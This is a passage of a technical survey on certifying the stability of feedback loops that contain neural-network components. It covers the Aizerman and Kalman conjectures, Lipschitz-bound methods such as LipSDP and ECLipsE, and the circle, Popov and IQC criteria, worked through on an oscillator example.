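### The conjectures of Aizerman and Kalman

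Fixed nonlinear functions do not destabilize the oscillator at lower gains than constants do. If this were true of every loop, an engineer could certify a static network by checking the eigenvalues for each constant gain in a range, without considering the network's shape.

Suppose a linear plant is in a loop with one scalar function Δ, and the loop is stable for Δ(z) = kz whenever k lies between k₁ and k₂. In 1949, M. A. Aizerman asked whether the loop is then globally stable for every function whose ratio Δ(z)/z stays between k₁ and k₂, and the claim that it is stable is called Aizerman's conjecture. According to *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021), he came to the question after a seminar in Moscow where he heard about work on the stability of the steam-engine governor. R. E. Kalman, who did not know of Aizerman's work, proposed a more cautious version in 1957, in which the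 slope of Δ must also stay between k₁ and k₂.

Both conjectures are false in general. Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexamples to the Kalman Conjectures*, review the history for plants in continuous time. Aizerman's conjecture is true for plants with two states, apart from a special case in which trajectories run off to infinity. V. A. Pliss found counterexamples with three states in 1958. Kalman's conjecture is true for plants with two or three states but fails for four or more. R. E. Fitts found the first counterexample to it in 1966 while experimenting with oscillations in nonlinear feedback systems.

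Kuznetsov and colleagues start from Fitts's system and construct smooth functions for which the loop has a periodic or even chaotic motion, although every constant gain in the range makes the loop stable. These motions are "hidden" attractors, meaning that trajectories starting near the equilibrium never reach them, so neither linearisation nor simulation from small initial states would find them.

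In discrete time the trouble begins sooner. Kalman's conjecture holds for plants with one state, but Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, give loops with only two states in which it fails. One of them is

y(k+1) = 1.8y(k) − 0.81y(k−1) − 2.1 sat(y(k))

where sat leaves its input unchanged between −1 and 1 and cuts it off outside. If a constant gain replaces 2.1 sat, the loop is stable for every gain from 0 up to 3.61. The slope of 2.1 sat is either 0 or 2.1, well inside this range, so the conjecture predicts that y always settles at zero.

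Instead, y can cycle forever through the values 1.276, 1.032, −1.276 and −1.032. For example, the value after 1.276 and 1.032 is 1.8 × 1.032 − 0.81 × 1.276 − 2.1 = −1.276. The cycle is stable. All four values lie where the saturation is flat, so the feedback does not respond to small deviations from the cycle, and they die out because the plant's eigenvalues are both 0.9. The loop is also stable near zero, where y shrinks at the same rate of 0.9 per step.

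Heath and colleagues show that a cycle of this kind exists for every slope above 2.035. The safe range for slope-restricted functions therefore ends no later than 2.035, little more than half of what the constants suggest. Carrasco, Heath and de la Sen had already shown how to replace the saturation with a smooth function and keep the counterexample, so the result does not depend on the saturation's corner.

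Another of their loops cycles with period three when the saturation cuts off at −2 and 1, but is stable when it cuts off at −1 and 1. Cycles appear when the lower cut-off is −1.585 or lower. This matters for machines that hold a set point or carry a constant load. Engineers measure each signal from its new equilibrium value, which makes a symmetric saturation asymmetric, so a proof that assumes symmetry would not cover the machine under load.

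Computers run learned controllers in discrete steps, and the oscillator's limit of 1 still holds if those steps are short enough. Suppose a computer measures x every h units of time and holds the force Δ(x) constant in between. The force then depends on a slightly old displacement, so it can do some net work. If L is the Lipschitz constant of Δ, this extra work over one interval is at most ½Lh times the integral of x'², while friction removes energy equal to 0.2 times the same integral. V therefore still falls from one measurement to the next whenever Lh < 0.4. With h = 0.1, the limit of 1 on the gain holds for every function whose Lipschitz constant is below 4.

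### Where constants do decide the matter

Aizerman's conjecture becomes true if the constants may be complex. If a loop is stable for every constant complex matrix Δ with norm below r, then it is stable for every nonlinear, time-varying or dynamic component with gain below r. This is because the complex radius equals the small-gain bound, which covers all of these components. Ilchmann and Mareels credit the equality of the radii for complex constants and dynamic components to Hinrichsen and Pritchard's *Destabilization by output feedback* (1992).

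Ilchmann and Mareels order the classes of components from narrowest to broadest. Constant components are a special case of time-varying linear ones, which are a special case of time-varying nonlinear ones, and dynamic components include all three. The stability radius can therefore only fall or stay the same as the class broadens. For the oscillator, the real radius is 1 for constant components, 0.311 for both time-varying classes, and 0.199 for dynamic components.

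The complex version is safe to use on any plant, but it requires the engineer to check many constants that no real component could equal. It applies to a ball of components centred on zero, so a range such as 0 to 3.61 first needs a loop shift.

The real version also holds for positive systems. Their real and complex radii are equal, and the limits for all the real classes lie between these two radii, so the limits are all equal. Take two tanks in series, q₁' = −q₁ + w and q₂' = q₁ − q₂, with a component that maps q₂ to w. The transfer function from w to q₂ is 1/(s + 1)², and its magnitude peaks at 1 at zero frequency. The limit is therefore 1 whether the component is a constant, a network, a switching gain or a filter.

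*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* uses a version of this result for several inputs and outputs. Suppose B and C have no negative entries and the network's output stays between Σ₁z and Σ₂z for two matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. The loop is then globally exponentially stable for every such network if A + BΣ₁C has no negative entries off its diagonal and A + BΣ₂C is stable. *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (2022) gives another proof for a single scalar function with lower limit zero. It also shows that when the function's slope stays in the range, the loop satisfies a stronger form of Kalman's conjecture, in which any two trajectories approach each other exponentially.

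## Bounding the gain of a neural network

To use a limit such as the oscillator's 0.199, an engineer needs a number for the network's gain. For all but very small networks, the practical choice is an upper bound computed from the weights. A loose bound makes the small-gain test more conservative than it already is. A network with a true gain of 0.15 fails the test if the engineer can only prove a bound of 0.30.

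Most methods bound the Lipschitz constant. When Δ(0) = 0, this is also a bound on the gain.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Every neuron in a ReLU network is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Once the on–off pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and its matrix of slopes is

J = W_l D_(l−1) W_(l−1) … D₁ W₁

where the W's are the weight matrices of the l layers and each D is diagonal, with a 1 for every neuron that is on. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of J over all the patterns that occur on some region of inputs. With 60 neurons there are 2⁶⁰ patterns on paper, about 10¹⁸, and finding out which of them occur is part of the problem. Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE* (2024), cite a 2018 result by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. The exact algorithms that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026)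 lists, such as mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound, take exponential time.

A network with two neurons already shows what can go wrong:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The network's weights are W₁ = [1; −1] and W₂ = [1, −1]. One neuron is on for positive x and the other for negative x, so the slope is always 1. The slope would be 2 if both neurons were on together, but no input turns both on. A method that fails to rule out that pattern will give a bound of 2.

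### Sampled gradients

Automatic differentiation gives the exact gradient at any chosen input, so it is tempting to sample many inputs and take the largest gradient. The result is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a certificate needs an upper bound. Consider

f(x) = 0.1x + 5 ReLU(x − 1) − 5 ReLU(x − 1.001)

The slope is 0.1 everywhere except between 1 and 1.001, where it is 5.1. Ten thousand random samples between −10 and 10 have a 61 per cent chance of missing the steep piece, in which case the estimate of the maximum slope is 0.1. Sampling is still useful for showing how much tighter an upper bound could be.

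### The product of layer norms

The simplest upper bound needs only the weight matrices. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never have a slope above 1, so each layer stretches a difference between two signals by at most the largest singular value of its matrix. Multiplying these norms gives

‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ ≤ ‖W_l‖ … ‖W₁‖ ‖z₁ − z₂‖

Computing this bound requires the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, so the computation grows in proportion to the depth. But the bound assumes the worst case, in which every layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most and the activations don't weaken the signal.

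In the two-neuron example both norms are √2, so their product is 2. Stacking L copies raises the product to 2^L, although the network's output still equals its input. With ten copies the bound is 1,024. If the last layer also multiplies by 0.15, the network acts as a weak spring that does not come close to destabilizing the oscillator, but the product bound is about 154.

### Semidefinite programs: LipSDP

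Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, it turns the slope limits of the activations into quadratic constraints and finds the bound with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. Take two inputs to the network. If the inputs to one neuron differ by d and its outputs by p, a slope between 0 and 1 means that p(d − p) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers λᵢ, one per neuron, and the largest F such that

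|δx|² − F|δy|² ≥ Σ λᵢ pᵢ(dᵢ − pᵢ)

holds for every δx and every choice of the p's, where δx and δy are the differences in the network's input and output. The right-hand side is never negative for the real network, so |δy| ≤ |δx|/√F. Both sides are quadratic in the differences, and the condition is therefore an LMI in the λ's and F.

Changing one sign in the earlier example shows how this helps:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

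The product of norms is again 2, but now d₁ = δx and d₂ = −δx. With both multipliers equal to 2 and F = 1, the left side minus the right side is (δx − p₁ + p₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves a bound of 1, which is exact. The bound improves because, with these output weights, the two neurons' contributions would cancel if both had slope 1.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), however, LipSDP's bound is no tighter than the product. The constraints allow both neurons to have slope 1, which gives an output difference of 2δx, and for L copies the bound is still 2^L. A tighter bound would need a constraint on the pair, but each LipSDP constraint covers only one neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a version with multipliers that link different neurons, but Pauli and colleagues later found a counterexample to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained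 Networks* (2025) notes that separate multipliers avoid the problem. The two remaining valid versions are LipSDP-Neuron, with one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, with one per layer, which is faster but looser.

The drawback is computation time, which Xu and Sivaranjani put at order n⁴m⁴ for n hidden layers of m neurons. Doubling the depth therefore makes the computation take about 16 times as long.

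### One layer at a time: ECLipsE

ECLipsE splits LipSDP's large matrix condition into one small condition per layer. Starting from M₀ = I, it computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ

where Λᵢ is the diagonal matrix of layer i's multipliers. The bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_l M_(l−1)⁻¹ W_lᵀ. For given multipliers this splitting is exact. The approximation lies in how ECLipsE chooses them: it fixes each Λᵢ by a small semidefinite program that uses only the next layer's weights, and never goes back to revise it. The cost falls to order nm⁴.

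A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, sets Λᵢ = λᵢI with λᵢ = 2/‖WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ‖. It needs no optimisation, and its cost is of order nm³. For |x| this gives λ₁ = 1 and

M₁ = [[¾, ¼], [¼, ¾]]

and a bound of √2. ECLipsE itself finds 1. The difference decides whether the component 0.15|x| passes the oscillator's test, since 0.15√2 = 0.212 is above 0.199. An earlier letter, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), *Compositional Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, uses the same λ₁ but handles the last layer by multiplying by its norm, which brings the bound for |x| back to 2.

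Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on randomly generated ReLU networks, using a laptop and a 15-minute time limit. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the product of layer norms for the same network, with the computing time in brackets.

| Method | 50 layers of 20 neurons | 20 layers of 80 neurons | 100 layers of 80 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.621 (0.006 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) | 0.751 (0.14 s) |
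| LipSDP-Layer | 0.619 (24 s) | 0.878 (125 s) | over the limit |
| ECLipsE | 0.382 (17 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.557 (157 s) |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.379 (83 s) | 0.765 (303 s) | over the limit |

ECLipsE's bound is less than 1 per cent looser than LipSDP-Neuron's on networks where both methods finish. ECLipsE scales worse with width than with depth, and it exceeded a 30-minute limit on a network with 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer, but its bound was 91 per cent of the product of the layers' norms.

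LipSDP can also handle deep networks if the user splits them into pieces and multiplies the pieces' bounds. For a network with 50 layers of 150 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron gave 0.758 in 451 seconds with splitting, while ECLipsE gave 0.744 in 388 seconds without it.

Nobody computed the true constant, so these ratios don't measure how far any of the bounds is from it. The networks also had random weights, which may be quite different from trained weights. On four trained three-layer networks, all the semidefinite methods and ECLipsE-Fast gave similar bounds.

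The comparison's figures for CPLip, a method based on work by Combettes and Pesquet, look wrong. They make CPLip appear to be the tightest method on small networks, but they are almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's throughout, and a method from the same work was among the loosest in Xu and Sivaranjani's later tests. The most likely explanation seems to be a missing factor of 2.

### Tighter bounds since 2025

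The methods so far give bounds that hold for all inputs, including ones the network will never receive. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant only on a ball with a chosen centre and radius r. At each layer, the algorithm first bounds how strongly each neuron's input depends on the network's input. If that bound is K and a neuron's input is v at the centre of the ball, that input stays between v − Kr and v + Kr throughout the ball. This range often gives tighter limits on the activation function's slope. A ReLU whose input stays positive has slope 1, and a tanh whose input stays above 2 has a slope of at most about 0.07. The algorithm then applies an ECLipsE-type step with these tighter limits, so the amount of computation still grows in proportion to the depth.

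The improvement can be very large when the network is nearly flat on the ball. On a random network with 40 layers of 100 neurons and a ball of radius 1, the most accurate version gave a bound more than 10⁷ times smaller than the one from LipSDP-Neuron with the network split into pieces. In another test, on 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre had norm 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the certified bound fell until it was close to the gradient's norm. No valid bound can be smaller than that norm, so the certified bound was nearly tight at the smallest radius.

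For a feedback loop, the ball has to contain the equilibrium, which limits the benefit for some networks. In the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a ball of radius 1 around x = 2 keeps one neuron on and the other off, and the bound is exactly 1. But any ball around zero contains the kink of both neurons, so the bound is 2 again. Any ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = cf(x) for every positive c, so its true Lipschitz constant on any ball around zero equals the global one. A tanh network without biases is almost linear near zero because its slopes change gradually, so the bound there approaches the norm of the product W_l … W₁, which can be far below the product of the norms.

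*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes new variants of ECLipsE-Fast for computing global bounds. They keep its closed-form steps but choose the multipliers by other rules, and often give tighter bounds. The paper also describes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal value, so that first-order methods can solve it with much less memory. However, the bound is guaranteed to match that of LipSDP only at the optimum. LipDiff, which also relies on eigenvalue optimisation, returned a bound over 100,000 times the product of norms for the network with 50 layers of 20 neurons in the table, perhaps because it stopped far from the optimum.

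With any of these bounds, the small-gain test of the whole loop is an LMI whose size does not depend on the network's depth. Bounding the network's gain by a single number discards information about how the network and the plant interact, and Wang and colleagues' own method restores some of it.

### Constant, regional constant and gain

The function f from the sampling example has a global Lipschitz constant of 5.1, but its steep piece is so short that it raises the output by only 0.005. The largest value of |f(x)|/|x| is 0.105. In the oscillator loop, f therefore passes the small-gain test but fails the incremental one, as 0.1x sin(10x) did. For an engineer who only needs stability at one equilibrium, the Lipschitz constant can be too conservative and rule out functions that the small-gain test would certify.

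The gain and the Lipschitz constant can also differ on a region. For |x| ≤ 0.3, the component x³ has a gain of 0.09, as before, but a Lipschitz constant of 0.27, which is above 0.199.

A Lipschitz bound can help find the gain when the network has few inputs. Suppose an engineer evaluates f every 0.001 between −10 and 10. No input is more than 0.0005 from a sample, so f changes by at most 5.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00255 between an input and its nearest sample. This proves a gain of at most about 0.11 for |x| ≥ 0.5, and for |x| < 0.5 the function is exactly 0.1x, so its gain there is 0.1. The method takes about 20,000 evaluations for one input, but with four inputs and the same spacing it would take 1.6 × 10¹⁷. A looser Lipschitz bound would require a finer grid.

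### Networks with a nonzero output at zero

Trained networks usually have biases, so their output at zero input is rarely zero. Take the oscillator with

w = 0.15 tanh(x + 1)

At x = 0 the force is 0.114, so |w|/|x| grows without limit near zero and the gain is infinite. Treating the constant force as an outside signal does not help, because a force that never stops has infinite energy.

Measuring from the loop's equilibrium, as before, solves this. The mass rests where x = 0.15 tanh(x + 1), at x* = 0.121. With e = x − x*, the component becomes

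Δ(e) = 0.15 tanh(x* + e + 1) − 0.15 tanh(x* + 1)

which is zero at e = 0. Recentring leaves the Lipschitz constant at 0.15, and the gain is now 0.118. The loop passes the test, and the mass settles at 0.121. Simply deleting the constant 0.114 from the network's output would move the equilibrium to zero, but that would be a different controller.

Wang and colleagues note that biases can also leave a loop without any equilibrium. This cannot happen when a network with Lipschitz constant L satisfies the incremental small-gain condition with a stable linear G. An equilibrium solves z = G(0)f(z), and ‖G(0)‖L ≤ ‖G‖L < 1, so the contraction argument gives exactly one solution. Wang and colleagues show that in more general loops, all trajectories can approach one another without settling at any point.

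### Networks built to respect a limit

An engineer who can choose the network can impose the gain limit during training. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Each matrix then has norm 1, so a network whose output is scaled by 0.19 always passes the oscillator's test. Training code usually estimates the singular values with a few steps of power iteration, which can underestimate them, so a certificate needs a more accurate calculation after training.

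The method limits the product of norms, so it is also as loose as that bound. Normalising the network for |x| gives |x|/2, and no other ReLU network with one hidden layer and a norm product of 1 can do better around zero. Suppose the hidden and output weights are vectors a and c of length at most 1. The slope at any input is the sum of cᵢaᵢ over the neurons that are on, so it changes by at most Σ|cᵢaᵢ| ≤ 1 from one side of zero to the other, whereas the slope of |x| changes by 2.

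Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, build the limit into each layer in a less restrictive way. Their layer maps h to

√2 AᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I

where φ is the activation and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. A formula called the Cayley transform produces suitable matrices A and B from unconstrained parameters, so ordinary training methods work without a projection or a penalty.

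The proof that this layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 uses the same slope condition as LipSDP. Let the layer's input change by δ and the activations' outputs by p, and write u = BᵀΨp. Weighting the slope conditions by the squares of Ψ's entries and adding them gives |Ψp|² ≤ √2 uᵀδ. The squared change in the layer's output is then

2|Ψp|² − 2|u|² ≤ 2√2 uᵀδ − 2|u|² = |δ|² − |δ − √2u|²

which is at most |δ|². Choosing A = [1; 1]/√2, B = [1; −1]/√2, Ψ = I and b = 0 gives exactly |x|, twice what spectral normalisation allows. The function x is still out of reach on the whole line for one such layer with ReLU, since LipSDP's bound for it is 2. On a limited range a bias solves this, because ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x for every x above −10.

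How much accuracy a network loses under a gain limit depends on how steep a function the task needs. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, one of them with a penalty on its gradients. Both classified at least 98 per cent of the test digits correctly, and the penalised network had smaller regional Lipschitz bounds and was more robust to adversarial changes to the images. However, the penalty does not enforce a limit, and the product of norms for the penalised network was still 236. Digit recognition is also an undemanding test of this trade-off. In the oscillator example, a controller with a gain limit of 0.19 cannot cancel or add more than 19 per cent of the spring force, however long it is trained.

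## Certificates that use sign, slope and phase

Limiting the gain to 0.19 keeps the oscillator safe but makes the controller weak. Much of this weakness is avoidable, because a gain bound restricts only the size of the force, regardless of whether it brakes or drives the mass. An engineer who can also show which way the force points, how steeply it changes or how late it arrives can certify components with a much larger gain.

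### Passivity

Suppose the component measures the velocity, z = x', and returns a force w. The product zw is then the power that the force delivers to the mass, and −Δ is passive, in the sense introduced earlier, if

∫ zw dt ≤ 0, from 0 to T, for every T

The energy ½x² + ½x'² again changes at the rate −0.2x'² + x'w. The integral of 0.2x'² therefore never exceeds the initial energy, so the velocity has finite energy however large the gain of Δ is. The brake w = −50x' passes, although its gain is 250 times the small-gain bound of 0.2 for a component whose only input is the velocity.

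Zames's first 1966 paper contains the general theorem that a negative-feedback loop is stable if one part is passive and the other is strictly passive with finite gain. For a linear G, passivity means that the real part of G(iω) is never negative or, for a matrix, that G + G* is positive semidefinite. Checking this takes one LMI, whose unknown is a symmetric matrix with the same dimension as the plant's state. The network, with braking law w = −N(z), has to satisfy N(z)·z ≥ 0 for every input z. This is easy to check with one input, since w only has to oppose z in sign. With several inputs, it is a verification problem of its own.

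Because of the friction, the same argument still works even if a velocity component delivers up to kx'² of power, for any k below 0.2. The limit of 0.2 therefore applies only to forces that push the mass in the direction it is moving.

Passivity is less useful for components that take the displacement as input. The oscillator's G(iω) has a negative real part at every frequency above 1, so the passivity theorem fails to certify even the extra spring w = −3x, which is harmless.

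### The circle criterion

A static component is sector-bounded if the ratio of its output to its input stays between two numbers α and β:

(w − αz)(βz − w) ≥ 0

Let c = (α + β)/2 be the centre of this range and r = (β − α)/2 its half-width. Multiplying out turns the left-hand side into r²z² − (w − cz)², so the inequality means exactly that |w − cz| ≤ r|z|. In other words, the component minus its centre line has a gain of at most r. Loop shifting moves cz into the linear part, and the small-gain condition becomes

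r‖G/(1 − cG)‖ < 1

provided that the shifted linear part is stable. This is the circle criterion. Drawn in the complex plane, it keeps the curve G(iω) on the correct side of a circle through 1/α and 1/β, which is where the name comes from.

For the oscillator, the shifted spring has stiffness 1 − c, so the condition is r < 0.2√(0.99 − c). A component that can only soften the spring has α = 0 and c = r = β/2, and solving the quadratic gives a limit of β = 0.36. A component that can only stiffen the spring may have ratios down to −0.44. When the range of ratios is symmetric, c = 0 and the condition reduces to the small-gain bound of 0.199.

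The circle criterion requires two numbers for Δ and one norm calculation for G. Like the small-gain condition, it covers ratios that vary with time, but it is still not exact for them. For a gain that varies between 0 and β, the half-cycle calculation used earlier for switching gains gives a true limit on β of about 0.53. The circle criterion gives a lower limit because, for one scalar component, it is equivalent to the existence of a single quadratic Lyapunov function, which stability does not require.

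### The Popov criterion

If Δ is a fixed function, there is another fact to use. The product wz' is the rate of change of the integral of Δ from 0 to z, so over any motion that starts and ends at z = 0,

∫ wz' dt = 0

V. M. Popov's criterion of 1961 adds a multiple q of this integral to the sector inequality. For ratios between 0 and k, the sector inequality is w(z − w/k) ≥ 0, and the combined test is

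Re[(1 + iωq)G(iω)] < 1/k at every frequency, for some real q

For the oscillator, setting q = −5 turns the criterion into k(1 − 2ω²) < 1 − 1.96ω² + ω⁴, which holds at every ω whenever k < 1. The criterion therefore gives the true limit of 1 on k for fixed functions that soften the spring. A similar calculation with q = 5 shows that k has no limit for fixed functions that stiffen the spring.

In the time domain, q adds a multiple of ∫Δ to a quadratic Lyapunov function. The energy function used earlier to prove the limit of 1 has this form. Each nonlinearity adds one number to choose. With a single nonlinearity, an engineer can find q on paper by plotting ω Im G against Re G and looking for a straight line through 1/k with the whole curve on one side.

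The argument fails if Δ changes with time, because wz' is then no longer the derivative of a function of z. No such argument could cover every time-varying Δ, since a gain that switches between 0 and 0.6 destabilises the oscillator. The argument also fails in discrete time, where the sum of Δ(z(k))(z(k+1) − z(k)) need not be zero even when z returns to its starting value.

### O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers

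A limit on the slope of Δ repairs the discrete-time argument and gives much more besides. Suppose Δ never decreases and Δ(0) = 0. Its integral Φ is then a convex function, and a convex function lies above its tangents:

Φ(z(t − τ)) − Φ(z(t)) ≥ w(t)(z(t − τ) − z(t))

Integrate over all time. For signals of finite energy the two terms on the left cancel, which leaves

∫ w(t)(z(t) − z(t − τ)) dt ≥ 0

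for every delay τ, positive or negative. So the output is at least as well aligned with the present input as with any shifted copy of it. Averages of such inequalities over many delays also hold, and one can add them to the sector inequality. If the slope lies between 0 and k, replacing z by z − w/k gives a sharper version. R. P. O'Shea proposed multipliers of this kind in the 1960s, and Zames and Falb developed them in *Stability conditions for systems with monotone and slope-restricted nonlinearities* (1968).

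One delay is enough to make a large difference in the loop that served earlier as a counterexample to Kalman's conjecture,

y(k+1) = 1.8y(k) − 0.81y(k−1) − φ(y(k))

where the slope of φ lies between 0 and K. Using a delay of one step, with a weight just below 1, the test becomes

1/K > (1.61 − 2 cos ω)/(1.81 − 1.8 cos ω)² at every frequency

The right-hand side is largest at cos ω = 0.604, which gives K < 1.30.

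| What the test uses about φ | Largest certified K |
|---|---|
| Gain at most K | 0.010 |
| Ratio of output to input between 0 and K | 0.079 |
| Slope between 0 and K, one-step delay | 1.30 |

Above 2.035, some functions make this loop cycle forever, so 1.30 is more than half of the best possible value. The gain bound is 200 times too small. Searching over many delays can't do worse, but each delay adds memory to the test and enlarges the LMI. A full search would cover infinitely many weights, so in practice the user picks a finite family.

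### Integral quadratic constraints

All these inequalities are quadratic in the component's input and output. Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System analysis via integral quadratic constraints*, put them into one theorem. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) has the form

∫ [ẑ; ŵ]* Π(iω) [ẑ; ŵ] dω ≥ 0

where the hats denote Fourier transforms and the matrix Π is the multiplier. The theorem requires a stable G. For every τ between 0 and 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ must be well posed, and τΔ must satisfy the constraint. The loop is then stable if, for some ε > 0,

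[G; I]* Π [G; I] ≤ −εI at every frequency

With Π = diag(δ², −1), this becomes δ²|G|² < 1 with a margin, which is the small-gain condition. For a sector [α, β], Π has −αβ and −1 on the diagonal and (α + β)/2 off the diagonal, which gives the circle criterion. The sector must contain zero because τΔ has to satisfy the constraint at τ = 0. Other sectors first need a loop shift.

The proof also uses the small-gain theorem. Together, the two inequalities bound amplification by the same constant for every τ. The loop is stable at τ = 0, and raising τ by a small step changes the component so little that the loop remains stable by the small-gain theorem. Because the amplification bound doesn't depend on τ, the same step size works each time, so a finite number of steps reaches τ = 1.

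IQCs are useful in practice because they can be combined. A component that satisfies several constraints also satisfies any sum of them with non-negative weights, and a computer can search for the weights. Constraints on different components combine in the same way, and if they are all gain bounds, the result is the scaled small-gain test. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma replaces the condition at infinitely many frequencies with one LMI. The LMI's unknown matrix has one row for each state of the plant and each state of the filters in Π, so more detailed multipliers make the problem larger.

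Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, stress the difference between hard IQCs, which hold over every finite interval from 0 to T, and soft IQCs, which hold only over infinite time. The difference matters for local results because proving that the state never leaves a region requires a statement about each moment. Hard IQCs are therefore the natural choice for estimating a region of attraction.

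### Gain at some frequencies, phase at others

A single-channel linear time-invariant loop reaches the edge of stability only if Δ(iω)G(iω) = 1 at some frequency ω, which requires the gains to multiply to one and the phases to cancel. A certificate therefore needs to exclude only one of these at each frequency, and which one it excludes can vary with frequency.

The component Δ(s) = κ/(s + 1) represents displacement feedback of strength κ followed by a slow actuator. At κ = 0.5 it fails the small-gain test by a factor of 2.5, but the loop is stable for every κ between 0 and 1. At every positive frequency, the component and the oscillator both delay the signal, by at most 270° together, so their phases never cancel. At zero frequency, their gains multiply to κ, which is less than 1. The Routh–Hurwitz test confirms that the loop is stable. By contrast, the all-pass filter that destabilises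 the oscillator with a gain of 0.199 advances the signal by 84° at resonance, which exactly cancels the oscillator's delay.

For systems with several channels, the phase of a matrix A is usually defined as the set of angles of x*Ax/|x|² over all nonzero complex vectors x. If none of these values is zero, the angles fill a sector narrower than 180°. Ponomarev (2026), in *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis*, starts from a known theorem for two stable systems in negative feedback. The loop is stable if, at each frequency, either the product of the gains is below one or the sum of the two phase sectors does not include 180°.

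Extending this to larger networks of systems is awkward. Gains multiply along a chain, but the phase sector of a product of matrices can be wider than the sum of the sectors. Ponomarev bounds the excess with the Crawford number c(A), the distance from zero to the nearest value of x*Ax/|x|², and the quantity

δ(A) = √(1/(c(A)c(A⁻¹)) − 1)

which is zero only if A is a multiple of the identity. For two matrices, the sector of the product is at most the sum of the sectors widened by arcsin(δ₁δ₂) on each side, as long as δ₁δ₂ < 1. For example, squaring a diagonal matrix with phases of ±20° gives phases of ±40°, and the bound gives about ±47.6°.

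The bounds let an analyst work from inner loops to outer ones. In one example, the feedback around a plant G is the identity plus an error of norm at most ε. With ε = 0.2, the older theorem requires that, at each frequency, either the gain of G is below 0.83 or its phases stay at least 11.5° from 180°. Ponomarev adds a third option, in which the Crawford number exceeds 1.25 and the phases only have to avoid 180°. A plant with high gain in every direction can therefore pass even if it fails the older test.

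This theory covers only linear time-invariant parts. A tanh network turns one sinusoid into several, so it has no phase in this sense. The condition therefore applies to the network's linearisation, or to the actuators and sensors around it. Ponomarev's three examples are analytical, and none contains a learned component.

### One constraint per neuron

Yin and colleagues (2020) certify a loop with a whole network by cutting the loop at every activation function, as described at the start, which keeps the weights exact. Each activation gets its own inequality, and a single LMI combines these inequalities with the plant. The method applies to state-feedback controllers for discrete-time plants.

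The calculation begins with a guess at how far the inputs of the first layer will stray from equilibrium, say at most v̄ᵢ for neuron i. This bound gives the range of each neuron's output, and those ranges give the input ranges of the next layer. The weights map the centres of the output ranges to the centres of the input ranges, and the half-width of each input range is the sum of the incoming half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Each neuron's input range then gives a tighter sector. For example, tanh has the sector from 0 to 1 on the whole line, but on inputs between −v̄ and v̄ the lower limit rises to tanh(v̄)/v̄.

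Measure all signals from equilibrium, and let vᵢ and wᵢ be the input and output of neuron i. The LMI looks for a function V = qᵀPq, with P positive definite, and non-negative multipliers λᵢ such that

V(q(k+1)) − V(q(k)) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all nonzero combinations of the state and the neuron outputs. For the true network every term of the sum is non-negative, so V must fall. A second condition, WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ v̄ᵢ² for each row Wᵢ of the first weight matrix, makes the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 fit inside the region where the guess holds. A state that starts in the ellipsoid therefore satisfies the sectors, V falls, the next state is in the ellipsoid too, and so on for ever. The ellipsoid is a certified part of the region of attraction, and minimising the trace of P tends to make it large.

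The continuous-time version with one neuron is small enough to solve by hand. Let the oscillator's network be w = 0.5 tanh x. Its global sector, from 0 to 0.5, exceeds the limit of 0.36, so no quadratic V works everywhere. On |x| ≤ v̄, the sector runs from 0.5 tanh(v̄)/v̄ to 0.5, and the circle criterion holds as long as v̄ is below about 2.80. Near that limit the solution approaches

V = 0.66x² + 0.2xx' + x'²

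up to scale, and its ellipse covers releases from rest at up to about 2.78. The loop is in fact stable from every starting state, as the Popov criterion shows. For w = x³, the same calculation certifies releases from rest at up to almost 0.6. The small-gain argument reached 0.21, and the true limit is 1.

### The pendulum and the vehicle

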